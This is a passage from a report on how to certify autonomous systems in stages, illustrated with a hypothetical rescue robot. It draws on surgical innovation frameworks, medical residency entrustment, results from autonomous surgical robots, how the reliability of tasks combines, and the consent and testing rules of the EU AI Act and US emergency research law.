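In the drone example, Bakirtzis and colleagues can respond to a bad result by changing the design, the surroundings or the permission. IDA's scheme largely lacks this freedom because it works best when the design stays fixed. However, every design change makes some of the earlier evidence out of date. Bakirtzis and colleagues consider certification successful once the model and the tests agree, but agreement in the contexts already tested doesn't guarantee agreement in the next one. They acknowledge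 that no certification process can be perfect, so they want testing to continue.

#### Envelope expansion

An aircraft's envelope is the range of conditions in which its designers intend it to fly. If it flies too fast, the structure may fail, and if it flies too slowly, it stalls. O'Connor, a former Air Force flight test engineer, says that testers start in the "heart of the envelope", where they most trust the design and the models. After taxi tests at low and high speed, the first flight is often just a takeoff, a brief circuit of the airfield and a landing. Testers then try more demanding conditions step by step until the aircraft has performed safely at the limits of its design. The results determine the limits for ordinary pilots, which may be stricter than the design limits.

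Envelope expansion suits aircraft because a small increase in speed usually changes their behavior only a little, and engineers can compare each flight with their predictions before trying the next. With a rescue robot, testers often can't tell which building is one step harder than the last, since a wet floor may cause more trouble than an extra story. O'Connor accepts that the envelope of an AI system may have many more dimensions, that it may keep changing if the system keeps learning, and that such a system can misbehave even within its accepted limits. The method still seems a good way to widen the limits on conditions that testers can measure and order, such as the slope of the floor or the weight of the casualty.

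#### IDEAL

Surgeons often change a new operation while they are still learning it, and the IDEAL framework allows for this. Stage 0 is preclinical work. In stage 1, surgeons try the procedure on fewer than ten highly selected patients, according to *The IDEAL framework in neurosurgery*. In stage 2a, they treat a few more selected patients and record each modification until they have a stable version. In stage 2b, several hospitals study the procedure and settle which patients should receive it and how. Stage 3 compares it with standard treatment, typically in a randomized trial, and stage 4 follows patients in long-term registries.

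IDEAL has two features that would improve IDA's scheme. The first is a stage before the large comparison in which the design may change. The rescue robot's developers will certainly find faults in the first missions, so a plan that allows time to correct them is more realistic than one that assumes a finished system. The second is that Stage 3 tests whether the new procedure is better than the old one. A robot that injures some casualties might still save more people than a human crew that has to wait outside until the building is stable, and evaluators could not learn this from the robot's safety record alone.

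Under the framework, surgeons should also register their protocols before recruiting patients for stage 2a and report failures as well as successes, according to *Challenges and potential solutions to the evaluation, monitoring, and regulation*. Researchers assign the stage to their own work and sometimes get it wrong. *Identifying and reporting modifications to surgical innovation* (2025), a review of 104 studies, found that most followed the recommended numbers of patients, surgeons and hospitals. But one study labelled its simulation stage 1, its first three patients stage 2a and the next 15 stage 2b, so each step appeared one stage more advanced than it was. A robot's developer would have a commercial reason to make the same mistake, which is a good reason to have someone else assign the stage.

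Patient numbers are an even poorer guide to the stage of an AI system. *From scanner to scalpel* (2026), which adapts IDEAL to AI in radiology and neurosurgery, points out that developers may train an algorithm on millions of past records and still have no evidence from live use. It bases the stage on factors such as the intended use, the risk and the diversity of sites. It also distinguishes evidence from past records, from silent use (where the algorithm runs on current patients without affecting their care), and from live use. By the same reasoning, a rescue robot that had completed a million simulated missions would still be at the beginning of a staged program.

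### What hospitals know about reducing supervision

IDA cites *Graded autonomy in medical education* (Halpern and Detsky, 2014) as its source for the residency model, but the article is largely about how American hospitals moved away from that model. Regulators restricted residents' hours and tightened supervision after the 1984 death of Libby Zion, a young patient in New York. Halpern and Detsky argue that residents gradually lost autonomy without good evidence that this helped. In one study they discuss, outcomes were no better when senior intensive-care doctors stayed in the hospital overnight than when residents there could telephone them. They wanted regulators to compare different models instead of setting "one rigid standard on the basis of conjecture alone".

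A later randomized trial supports their doubts. In *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety*, Finn, Metlay and colleagues (2018) had each of 22 senior physicians supervise hospital teams at two levels of supervision. More supervision did not significantly reduce medical errors. Ciarkowski, a hospital physician at the University of Utah, cautions that the trial took place at one center, in a program that emphasized residents' autonomy. However, a systematic review of 14 articles on clinical supervision found that closer supervision of work that was already supervised, such as surgery, improved both care and education, according to slides from ACOI, an association of osteopathic internists.

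The trial does not show that testers can safely reduce supervision of a robot. It compared two levels of supervision, and neither left residents to work entirely alone. Residents can also recognize when a task is beyond them and call for help.

Medical schools, however, have a careful procedure for deciding how much supervision a trainee needs. Since 2005, many have divided clinical work into *entrustable professional activities*, tasks that a supervisor can hand over to a trainee who has shown the necessary competence. *Subjectivity in Entrustment Decision-Making in the Clinical Workplace* (Kleijer, Pool and colleagues, 2026) compares a formal decision to entrust one of these activities to a license to practice that covers only that activity. Such a license closely resembles the permission for a single capability in IDA's scheme. The paper distinguishes the formal decision from the informal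 ones that supervisors make every day, such as whether to leave a trainee alone with a patient, which they can reverse the next morning. For the formal decision, it recommends that a team consider many observations from different people, gathered by watching the trainee directly, monitoring over time, holding structured conversations with the trainee, and reviewing the results of the care.

The supervision scales are more detailed than IDA's description. *Development, implementation, and evaluation of entrustable professional activities (EPAs)* includes one for radiation technologists in Taiwan. The trainee first only watches, then works together with a supervisor, and then works alone with a supervisor standing by. At the next three levels, the supervisor is no longer present but checks all of the work, then only the key items, and then only if necessary. After that the trainee works independently,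 and at the highest level teaches others. The middle levels would be useful for the rescue robot's search reports. A supervisor could first check every room the robot had searched, and later only the rooms it had reported as empty, where a mistake could leave someone behind.

It is also a good idea to give each permission an expiration date. *Developing an entrustable professional activity for providing health education and consultation* includes one in its description of an activity for occupational therapists, along with the activity's limits and the risks of failure. A permanent permission can stay in force after the evidence for it is out of date, but if a robot's permission expired, someone would have to justify renewing it.

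The weak point is the supervisors' judgment. Kleijer and colleagues report that ratings often vary more because of differences between supervisors than because of differences between trainees. They consider some of this legitimate, because experts notice different things. But Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, give a reason to be skeptical. They followed 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors through 455,120 hospital stays and found that doctors with high overall ratings at the end of residency had no better patient outcomes than those with low ratings. Doctors in the top quarter of the certification exam, however, had an 8% lower rate of patient deaths within seven days than those in the bottom quarter.

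The study suggests that a program should not widen a robot's permission mainly because its supervisors have come to feel comfortable with it. Standardized tests with an agreed way of scoring should also carry considerable weight. However, the study doesn't show that the ratings were worthless. It included only doctors who had completed their training, so it could not test whether ratings help to hold back residents who aren't ready. Its estimate of the difference in deaths between high-rated and low-rated doctors was also imprecise, ranging from 5.2% fewer to 10.6% more.

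### Where a robot differs from a resident

The residency model assumes that good work on easy cases is evidence of how someone will handle harder ones. This is reasonable for people. A resident who treats simple fractures well has shown that she understands anatomy, notices when something looks wrong and takes care, all of which will help her with a complicated fracture. Gray and colleagues found that answers to exam questions predicted how patients fared in the hospital, a striking example of how far human competence can carry over.

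A machine may do well on easy cases for reasons that don't carry over to harder ones. A robot that finds casualties by their warmth might succeed in a hundred recently damaged houses, then miss someone whose body has cooled under wet rubble. A doctor who understood why the first hundred people were warm would know to search differently. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* (2026) similarly warns that a model may pass exams and still fail when it has to deal with local protocols or an ambiguous patient history. Testers would have to measure how much less easy successes predict for a machine than for a person, because the difference will vary from system to system.

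IDA's scheme partly solves this problem. Shadow decisions test the harder task directly, so the authority doesn't have to infer from reconnaissance alone that the aircraft will choose targets well. But the aircraft can only record decisions about situations it meets on reconnaissance flights, and commanders may route those flights away from the defenses that an attack would have to get through. A later section covers how evaluators score these decisions.

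In *When to trust our learners?*, clinical teachers said that when deciding whether to trust a trainee, they considered humility, integrity and reliability as well as ability and experience. *AAPM WGEPA Report 437*, a guide for training medical physicists, covers admitting mistakes and knowing when to seek help. Hospitals can leave a resident alone at night partly because they expect the resident to call if something goes wrong. A robot will call for help only if its designers have built that function and it works in the situation at hand. Testers should therefore test separately whether the robot asks for help, including when it is confident but wrong.

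The other major difference is that developers copy software. A hospital that approves 500 residents will misjudge a few of them, but those residents will have different weaknesses, and the hospital can hold back the ones who do badly. If an authority misjudges one version of a robot's software and installs it in 500 robots, all of them will have the same fault and will do equally badly in the situation that exposes it, unless their hardware or surroundings differ.

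However, copied systems can pool their experience. If a fault in a surgical robot harms one patient in 10,000, a single robot performing two operations a day would take nearly 14 years, on average, to produce one case. A fleet of 500 would produce one about every ten days. The risk to each patient is the same, but the fleet reveals the fault much sooner, and every robot can receive the correction. Human surgeons share lessons too, but each has to learn them separately.

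Porter and colleagues expect built-in recording to support learning across a fleet, and the National Academies describe car fleets that already work this way. Developers refine the software using data the cars keep collecting. Some cars record selectively, when the software and the human driver disagree, which leaves less data to sort through.

This is a good reply, and a mature fleet will probably learn about rare faults faster than any group of human experts could. But this helps only if someone recognizes the fault and can stop the fleet before it does much more harm. That may be possible when operations are spread over months, but a major earthquake might call out every rescue robot in a country on the same day. The fault could then injure many people before anyone had read the first robot's records.

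A staged program for copied systems should therefore also limit how many machines use a new permission at first, much as IDEAL begins with a few patients and adds hospitals later. A small fleet limits the damage but collects evidence more slowly. Ten of the surgical robots would need about 500 days, on average, to reveal the same fault.

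## Dividing the mission and choosing what to field first

IDA's scheme starts with one low-risk capability, so someone has to divide the mission into capabilities and decide which comes first. Dividing the mission creates a problem because its tasks affect one another, so a robot can pass a separate test of every task and still fail the mission.

### Certifying one task at a time

The Department of Defense guidebook calls its version of this approach task-based certification. Testers have traditionally checked a system against individual pass-or-fail requirements. Under task-based certification, they check whether the system can perform a task the mission depends on, in the environment where it will have to do so. A rescue robot might meet every requirement for camera resolution, speed on rubble and battery life and still be unable to find anyone in a dusty stairwell.

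Testers break a complex task into subtasks, build realistic scenarios that include unexpected events, and take measurements including accuracy, completion time and safety. They repeat the evaluation as the system improves. The authority certifies the system for limited operations, excluding tasks at which the system has not proved trustworthy enough. Testers can benchmark the system against any existing standards for people who do the same work. For example, a fire service might require a robot to find as many hidden dummies in a training building as a human crew finds in the same time.

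The guidebook warns that realistic scenarios and suitable measures take a long time to develop, and that the method may need many simulation tools, test sites and experts. The method also assumes that the system's capabilities will grow over time, but some programs don't need them to. Scoring can be subjective, particularly for complex decisions. Testers can see whether a tourniquet has stopped the bleeding, but two paramedics may disagree about which of three casualties should leave the building first.

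Replacing judgment with numbers is also risky because, as Porter and colleagues point out, developers can optimize a system for whatever testers measure without making it better at the mission. If testers scored the robot's search by rooms covered per hour, a developer could score well by having it only glance through each doorway. Porter and colleagues recommend using several measures for each part of the mission, hiding the exact measures from the developer, testing at varied sites, and adding an overall judgment of the mission. They also note that military instructors already evaluate students' tactics largely by asking them to explain their decisions. Some subjectivity is probably worth accepting, as long as several evaluators score the same runs and record their disagreements.

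### Ranking the robot's capabilities

Five questions help to put capabilities in order:

- How severe is the worst harm that a plausible error could cause?
- How many people could one error harm?
- Can anyone reverse the error before the harm becomes permanent?
- How much time would a supervisor have to intervene?
- Is the capability useful without the riskier ones?

Evaluators can start with usefulness and set aside any capability that nobody would want yet, or that depends on another capability that does not yet have permission. They can then compare severity and reversibility together, since a dangerous mistake that someone can easily correct may be more acceptable than a smaller permanent one. If two capabilities are still close, the number of people exposed can decide between them. This method is better than scoring each answer from 1 to 5 and adding up the scores, because endangering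 only one person at a time could then offset a risk of paralysis.

The time available to intervene should be compared with the time a supervisor needs. Suppose the robot drags a casualty at 30 centimeters per second and the supervisor takes two seconds to notice a problem and stop the robot. The casualty travels another 60 centimeters, which is far too much for someone with a broken neck. Supervision offers little protection against that error, so moving people should rank as if the robot were unsupervised.

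The table applies the questions to the hypothetical rescue robot. The entries are rough judgments, and a real rescue service would need to make its own.

| Capability | Plausible serious error | People exposed | Can anyone reverse it? | Time to intervene | Useful without riskier capabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search the building and send back video | Knocks rubble onto someone | Anyone close to or below the robot | No | Seconds | Yes, rescuers can look before they enter |
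| 2. Report casualties | Misses someone in a room | Everyone it misses | Yes, while the search continues | Minutes to hours | Yes, with searching |
| 3. Deliver supplies | Gives water to someone who cannot swallow | Usually one | Sometimes | Seconds | Yes, for trapped people who are conscious |
| 4. Assess injuries | Rates a dying person as stable | That person, and others if the order of rescue is wrong | Yes, if a medic checks soon | Minutes | Yes, when there are few medics |
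| 5. Apply a tourniquet | Leaves it too loose | One | Yes, but only briefly | A few minutes at most | Yes, if no rescuer can reach the casualty |
| 6. Move people out | Makes a spinal injury worse | One, plus anyone near disturbed rubble | No | A second or less | Yes, where rescuers cannot enter |

Searching is the first task to field, even though falling rubble could kill someone. The other five tasks also require the robot to move through the building, so each carries this risk as well as its own. Designers can reduce the risk by making the robot light and forbidding it to push debris. Searching also lets rescuers see inside an unstable building before anyone enters it.

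It makes sense to include casualty reports in the first permission if the crew uses them only to decide where to look, and never treats a room as clear because the robot reported no one there. A casualty the robot misses is then no worse off than without the robot, provided that the crew searches as carefully as before. A tired crew with forty rooms to cover may search less carefully, so testers should watch what rescuers do after the robot passes a room without reporting anyone.

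False reports also send rescuers into danger needlessly. Porter and colleagues illustrate this with a detector that recognizes 99% of mined routes and correctly clears 95% of unmined ones. About 69% of its alarms are correct if one route in ten has mines, but only 17% are correct if one in a hundred does. In an office block where one room in a hundred is occupied, a casualty detector with the same error rates would send rescuers to five empty rooms for every occupied one. In a test building with dummies in half the rooms, 95% of its alarms would be correct. Testers therefore need a realistic estimate of what fraction of rooms will be occupied to judge how useful the reports are.

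The order of the third and fourth capabilities is debatable. Assessing injuries involves no contact, and a medic can check the result on video, but a mistake can put several people in the wrong order of priority. Delivery becomes much safer if the robot may bring only lights, radios and dressings, and needs separate permission to bring water. Narrowing a capability in this way is often easier than agreeing on its rank.

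### How the reliability of tasks combines

Now suppose the robot has permission for all six tasks, and a mission succeeds only if all six do. If the tasks fail independently, testers can multiply their success rates:

- At 99% each, the mission succeeds 0.99<sup>6</sup> ≈ 94% of the time.
- At 95% each, it succeeds 0.95<sup>6</sup> ≈ 74% of the time.
- For a mission success rate of 99%, each task needs 0.99<sup>1/6</sup> ≈ 99.83%, or about one failure in 600 attempts.

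*STITCH* (2024), which presents a system for robotic suturing, reports that earlier methods for single steps, such as picking up the needle or tying the knot, succeeded about 90% of the time, but that the success rate is often much lower when the steps are performed in sequence. Five independent steps at 90% would all succeed only 59% of the time.

Independence means that what happens in one task doesn't change the chance of success in the others. This is rarely true of a robot, because its tasks share sensors. Suppose each of the six tasks fails in 5% of missions. If dust on the camera causes all the failures, they may all occur in the same 5% of missions, in which case 95% of missions succeed. If no two failures occur in the same mission, 1 − 6 × 0.05 = 70% succeed. Assuming independence gives 0.95⁶ ≈ 74%, which is close to the bottom of this range.

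When steps of a mission share a weakness, the average success rate can be higher than multiplying the steps' success rates suggests, but that average can hide the fact that the robot is useless in dusty buildings. Shared sensors also weaken the robot's checks on itself. If it uses the same camera to place a tourniquet and to see whether the bleeding has stopped, dust on the lens can make it misplace the tourniquet and then keep it from noticing that the bleeding continues.

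The success rate can fall below 70% if errors carry over from one task to the next, because that lower limit assumes each task works as well during a mission as in its own test. In a separate test of the tourniquet, testers would probably show the robot exactly where the wound is, but on a mission it has to rely on its own assessment. Such errors can occur even if the earlier tasks all pass. An assessment might correctly report a bleeding left thigh but place the wound slightly too high or too low, which is good enough for a medic but not for the robot's tourniquet. To get the mission's success rate, testers have to multiply the first task's success rate by the second's *given that the first succeeded*, and so on down the sequence. If the first task succeeds 95% of the time, and each of the other five succeeds only 85% of the time when it starts from the robot's own earlier work, the whole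 mission succeeds 42% of the time.

Recovering from mistakes makes the whole mission more likely to succeed. Suppose each task succeeds 95% of the time at the first attempt, and the robot notices four out of five failures and tries again with the same chance of success. Each task then succeeds 98.8% of the time, and six independent tasks all succeed 93% of the time, compared with 74% without retries. But the robot can't recover from a mistake it doesn't notice, and a bleeding casualty may not have time for a second attempt. Retrying also can't undo a movement that has damaged a spinal cord.

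Multiplying the success rates of individual tasks is still useful for setting early targets, since it shows that 95% per task is far too low, but it cannot replace running the tasks together.

### What surgical robots have done so far

Some of the best current evidence on sequences of dangerous tasks comes from surgery. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Johns Hopkins robot that operated on eight gallbladders outside a living body and succeeded every time without human intervention. One part of its software plans the next step in words, and another turns the words into movements. The planner can give corrective instructions when a movement goes wrong.

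Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* reports that the robot identified ducts and arteries, grasped them, placed clips and cut with scissors in a sequence of 17 tasks. It took longer than a human surgeon. ZME Science wrote both that the robot removed gallbladders from pig cadavers and that it performed a phase of the operation. The second description seems more accurate, because Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) reports that the robot completed a portion of the surgery, and *ImitateCholec*, a dataset from 34 gallbladder operations on pig tissue, divides the clipping and cutting phase alone into 17 tasks.

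If each of the 136 tasks in the eight procedures (17 per procedure) had succeeded independently 99% of the time, with no recovery, the robot would have had about a 25% chance of completing all eight. So either the individual tasks were extremely reliable or the robot recovered from its mistakes. Kim and colleagues report that the planner improved recovery. But eight procedures is a small sample. A robot that succeeds only 69% of the time would still complete eight in a row about once in twenty tries. The robot also operated on dead tissue, which doesn't bleed or move with a patient's breathing. *SutureBot* (2025) adds that the tasks require notably less dexterity than suturing.

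The effect of recovery is clearest in *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026), which tested a robot that cuts out kidney tumors. When the robot replanned between cuts, it removed the tumor with a clean margin in all eight experiments, taking 12 minutes on average. It failed in all four experiments where it planned only once, puncturing the tumor in three and ending the fourth early because a tool came too close. If replanning made no difference, the chance that all four failures would fall in the group without it would be 1 in 495, so the benefit is unlikely to be luck even though the sample is small.

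In the most important successor, *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot on 849 recordings of a surgeon either removing the appendix from four live rabbits or rehearsing the steps. The robot then completed the operation in three of four other live rabbits, taking between 15 and 34 seconds to grasp the appendix, lift it and cut through it with an electrosurgical instrument. All four rabbits survived the following week.

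A surgeon placed the instruments, supervised the robot, and pressed a key to tell it which phase the operation had reached. The robot's own software was supposed to recognize the phase from the video, but its answer matched the surgeon's on only 24.6% of the steps. In earlier simulations, the chosen version of the software was given the correct phase, and it lifted the tissue, reached the cutting site and closed the instrument's jaws there in 81% of runs. When the same version relied on the phase recognizer instead, it did so in only 25%.

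The failure in the fourth rabbit also came from a handover. The robot's left arm was in an awkward position when the surgeon gave up control, and a safety limit stopped it before the learned software could act. The surgeon finished by hand. Yee and colleagues attribute the failure to the controller rather than the learned software. That distinction helps engineers fix the problem, but for a patient this would still count as a failed autonomous operation.

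Single steps are easier to test in living animals. *Modular magnetic soft robotic catheter enables visualized intervention in the pancreatobiliary tree* (2026) compared a robot with a human operator, each guiding a thin catheter into the pancreatic duct 11 times, in two live pigs. The robot took 223 seconds on average and the operator 253. This is good evidence for that step, but it doesn't show what the robot would do next.

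Clinical use is much further behind. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review of research up to March 2026, found that the evidence consisted of simulation benchmarks, demonstrations of particular tasks and limited clinical studies. Most commercial surgical robots still have no autonomy, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*. Jeff Jopling, a surgeon on the Johns Hopkins team, told Healthcare in Europe that residents often master different parts of an operation at different rates, and that robots could develop in the same modular way. The results so far fit that plan, but they also show that the connections between the parts still need testing after a robot has mastered each one.

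### Testing handovers and whole missions

Porter and colleagues use "emergence" for effects that arise when parts interact and that no part produces alone. A new module that connects directly to only one other part of a system may still affect everything downstream. They don't count it as emergence if a driverless car cuts through a cornfield because it cannot tell roads from other surfaces, since testers could have predicted the problem from that one weakness. Emergent effects are harder to find because each part may work as intended.

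Choosing between versions of a system by their scores on one part alone can even select the worse version. Yee and colleagues trained one version of their software on recordings in which two sensor signals were about a third of a second out of step. It predicted the surgeon's movements slightly better than the version trained with corrected timing, but in simulation it lifted the tissue in only 19% of runs, compared with 81% for the corrected version.

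For the rescue robot, testers should therefore test each handover as carefully as the tasks on either side of it:

- They should run each task on the robot's own earlier results, then make those results worse on purpose. For example, they could shift the reported position of a wound by two centimeters, then five, until the tourniquet fails.
- Each task should start from the positions in which the previous one really ends, including awkward ones like that of the arm in the fourth rabbit.
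- A supervisor should take over halfway through a task and later give control back, because the robot may have an outdated picture of where the casualty is.
- Testers should degrade or disconnect one module at a time and see how the others behave, as Porter and colleagues suggest for simulation.

Even if every handover works, testers need to run whole missions. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends a final evaluation in realistic missions, alongside the people and other machines that the system will work with. It warns that such tests need expensive infrastructure and staff, take time to coordinate, and may still leave out some threats. The other machines matter because autonomous systems can change each other's behavior without communicating, as Porter and colleagues point out. For example, a robot clearing a corridor may block the route another robot planned to use to carry someone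 out.

The staged order keeps this work manageable. If the authority adds the six capabilities one at a time in a fixed order, the robot only ever operates with six of the 63 possible combinations. Before each addition, testers can run missions in which the robot uses the new capability and those it already has, while people do the rest. In the first of these missions, the robot would only search and report, and a fire crew would treat and carry the casualties, who could be actors or dummies.

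Evaluators should score the mission by what happens to the casualties, but they learn little about the cause from success or failure alone. Porter and colleagues recommend also recording progress during the mission, much as football analysts track yards gained as well as the final score. An early decision, such as which staircase to take, can ruin the mission well before any visible failure, so evaluators might record how long the robot took to reach each casualty and how many safe exits remained after each decision.

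The missions also have to last long enough for one task to affect another. Suppose the robot brings a foil blanket to a trapped woman and moves on. The blanket reflects her body heat, so when the robot returns an hour later, its thermal camera doesn't detect her and it reports that nobody is there. The robot could pass separate tests of searching, reporting and delivering supplies, and testers would discover this problem only if they sent it back into a room it had already visited.

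## Obtaining permission and protecting the people exposed

Searching a building is the safest of the rescue robot's tasks, but it can still bring rubble down on someone who never agreed to the test. Before the first real mission, the developer needs permission from an authority and, as far as possible, from the people the robot might hurt.

### Who is exposed, and who can agree to it

The firefighters and supervisors who operate the robot are the easiest people to ask for consent, because they can study the test results, raise objections and decide in advance. Their consent may not be entirely free, because a firefighter may find it hard to refuse when the commander has volunteered the whole station. It would help if operators could decline through somebody outside their chain of command, without giving a reason.

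The people the mission serves are much less able to consent freely. Some casualties are unconscious. A woman pinned under a beam may be able to answer, but she will probably agree to anything if she sees no other help coming. The crew should still ask her over the robot's loudspeaker, since she may tell them that her neck hurts or that she would rather wait for a human. For casualties who cannot answer, someone has to decide beforehand whom the robot may touch and when it must stop, and that person should not work for the developer.

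Bystanders include other emergency crews and neighbors, including those who share a wall with the building. There are too many of them to ask each for consent, and they come and go. A cordon protects them better than a consent form would, as does limiting the system's operating domain to detached houses. A public authority can also approve the test on their behalf, as road regulators do when they issue permits for driverless cars in stages.

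A test can also affect people who are nowhere near it. Suppose the robot finds forty dummies in a training building and, because of a wrong setting, reports them to the real ambulance dispatcher. Someone across town who is having a heart attack then waits longer for an ambulance. The testers cannot ask for this person's consent because they don't know in advance who it will be. The only way to protect people like this is to make sure the test cannot affect them.

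### Real-world tests under the EU AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) exempts research and development before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, even if the developer describes the test as research. Article 60 sets the terms for such tests of high-risk systems outside a regulatory sandbox, a program in which a company develops its system under an authority's supervision. In July 2026, the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed which systems these terms apply to.

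Article 60 originally covered only the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as triaging emergency patients. The amendments extended it to products regulated by the laws in Section A of Annex I, including medical devices. They also moved machinery to Section B, alongside vehicles and aircraft. A new Article 60a lets each member state allow real-world tests of Section B products if it first adopts a framework and notifies the European Commission.

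The rescue robot would probably fall into all three categories. Assessing injuries resembles triage, the part that applies a tourniquet is likely to be a medical device, and a robot that drags people is machinery. Much depends on the purpose the developer declares. Under the amendments, software has a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, but not if it only improves performance or convenience. Software that stops the robot before it hits someone would therefore count, while software that finds a faster route probably would not.

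Article 60 has these main requirements:

- The developer submits a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, the body that polices product safety, and the authority approves it. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules that out.
- The test lasts no longer than necessary, and at most six months. The developer can extend it by another six months after notifying the authority and explaining why.
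- Participants give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason.
- Qualified people oversee the test.
- People can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

A developer should not treat 30 days without a response as a safety review. The time limit is also awkward for a rescue robot, because a year may pass without a large building collapse in the test area. The plan would have to include smaller incidents, such as gas explosions in houses, or cover several regions.

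Article 61, *Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions* (2024), requires that participants receive clear information beforehand about the test's purpose, conditions, expected duration and any "possible inconvenience", which could include a robot worsening a spinal injury. They must also learn how to withdraw and how to request the reversal of a decision. The developer must document their consent and give them a copy. The only exception to consent is for law enforcement, so an unconscious casualty, who cannot consent, cannot take part under these articles.

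Article 60 also suits only some of the robot's capabilities, because it requires that decisions can be reversed. It suits the assessment of injuries, provided that a medic checks each rating before anyone acts on it and can disregard a wrong one. It does not suit actions that could cause a spinal injury, which nobody could reverse.

Article 60a lists the parts of Article 60 that a national framework must include, and it leaves out the requirement for reversibility. This omission is understandable for vehicles, since braking cannot be undone. But it also means that a country could allow the robot to move people even though the harm might be permanent. The framework would still have to require consent and ensure a high level of protection for health and safety. It would also need a plan agreed between the developer and the authority, so silence would not count as approval.

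After a serious incident in a test under Article 60, the developer must reduce the risk immediately, or else suspend or end the test. The European Union generally requires developers to report serious incidents to the authority within 15 days, but the limit is 10 days after a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer may send an incomplete report first. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the search for causes. For medical devices, the Act's own reporting duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already deals with injuries. If a robot injures someone, the rescue service should stop its other robots the same day rather than wait for any of these deadlines.

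Neighbors may have no way to find out about a test. The developer registers it in an EU database, but only the authorities and the Commission can see the entry unless the developer agrees to make it public. Article 60a does not list registration among its requirements. Anyone can report a serious incident to the authority, which can then suspend the test or require changes. The right to report protects bystanders only if they know a test is under way, so the developer ought to publish the entry and post notices around the site.

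According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*, the new testing provisions have applied since August 2, 2026. The requirements for high-risk systems apply later, from December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2, 2028 for the products in Annex I. A developer can therefore begin testing well before it must meet the requirements that the tests are meant to check.

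### US medical research on people who cannot answer

In the United States, a study of a risky new medical device normally needs an investigational device exemption, which allows researchers to use an unapproved device on people. It also needs approval from an institutional review board, a committee that protects the people studied, and informed consent from each participant. Requiring consent in every case would make emergency research very difficult, since many emergency patients arrive unconscious. FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996) therefore created a narrow exception to the consent requirement.

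The conditions are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*. The board has to find that the study meets all of them, and a doctor who is not otherwise taking part in it has to agree:

- The patients' lives are in danger, the available treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and researchers need the study to find out whether the new treatment is safe and effective.
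- Patients cannot consent because of their condition, treatment cannot wait for a legal representative, and there is no reasonable way to identify future patients in advance.
- Patients may benefit directly. Animal and other preclinical studies support this expectation, and the risks are reasonable given the patients' condition and the standard treatment.
- Researchers could not practicably do the study without the exception.
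- The plan defines the period in which treatment could work. Researchers commit to trying to reach a legal representative within it and, if feasible, asking for consent. If no representative is available, they try to reach a family member, who can object.
- Researchers consult the communities involved, publish the plans, risks and expected benefits beforehand, and publish the results afterwards.
- An independent committee monitors the data.

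Suppose a man is unconscious and bleeding heavily from his thigh, and no rescuer can reach him for an hour. A study of the robot's tourniquet could well include him, because the alternative is to let him bleed. He should not be in the study if a paramedic is standing in the doorway and can apply a tourniquet by hand. The study plan would need a rule that an incident commander can apply in seconds, such as using the robot only when nobody can reach the casualty within three minutes.

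The time available also determines how hard researchers must try to reach the family. Severe bleeding leaves a few minutes, so they will often fail. When a trapped casualty is unconscious but stable, researchers may have hours, and they could not justify going ahead without calling anyone. During a mission, one team member's only job should be to contact the family, using a prepared explanation of what the robot would do.

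Community consultation is harder for earthquakes than for hospital research, because nobody knows where the patients will come from. The developer could choose a few fire districts, consult people there, and keep the robot within those districts until the study ends. The residents don't vote on the study, and consulting them doesn't replace each patient's consent. But they may know things the developer has overlooked, such as that many people in one apartment block don't understand the language the robot speaks.

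The exception also requires a separate application for studies that may include patients who cannot consent, even if the same device already has an exemption, so permission to try the robot's tourniquet on consenting volunteers would not extend to unconscious casualties. In its 2013 update to *Exception from Informed Consent Requirements for Emergency Research* (2011), FDA clarified that no one can apply for a waiver of the exception's requirements, and that the developer may hire an existing independent monitoring committee instead of setting up a new one.

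Afterwards, the researchers must tell the patient, as soon as feasible, about the study and the right to leave it. If the patient is still incapacitated, they tell a representative or a relative. If the patient died before the researchers could reach anyone, they still try to inform the family. A survivor can't withdraw from a completed rescue but can refuse further examinations.

This model suits the use of the tourniquet on an unconscious casualty much better than the AI Act does. But it covers only medical products, and a robot that only searches for people may not be one. It also protects the patient in the study, not someone in the next room who might be hit when the robot disturbs the rubble. The review board should consider that person too, although the exception sets no conditions for doing so.

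Europe's Medical Device Regulation has a similar emergency provision, which allows researchers to obtain consent after treatment has begun if they meet strict conditions. One condition is that the study poses minimal risk and burden compared with standard treatment. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act leave other EU testing law in place but do not make clear whether a study under this provision could skip the consent that Article 60 requires. A developer would need a written answer from the authorities before taking the robot to a real emergency.

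### Whether it is right to test on the public

A test can be legal and still be unethical. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology, proposes sixteen conditions for introducing new technology responsibly. He calls a technology experimental when there is too little operating experience to assess its benefits and risks easily, which is clearly true of the rescue robot.

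Some of his conditions closely resemble staged testing. There should be no other reasonable way to learn about the risks. Those in charge should contain the risks as far as they reasonably can, monitor what happens, expand gradually, and be able and willing to stop. It should also be reasonable to expect some benefit to society, and everyone should know who is responsible for what.

Other conditions concern the people exposed. They should know about the experiment, have some influence over it and be able to withdraw, and a democratically legitimate body should approve it. Vulnerable people should be left out of the experiment, receive extra protection or benefit particularly from the experiment. Hazards and benefits should be fairly distributed, and harm should be reversible or, where that is impossible, compensated.

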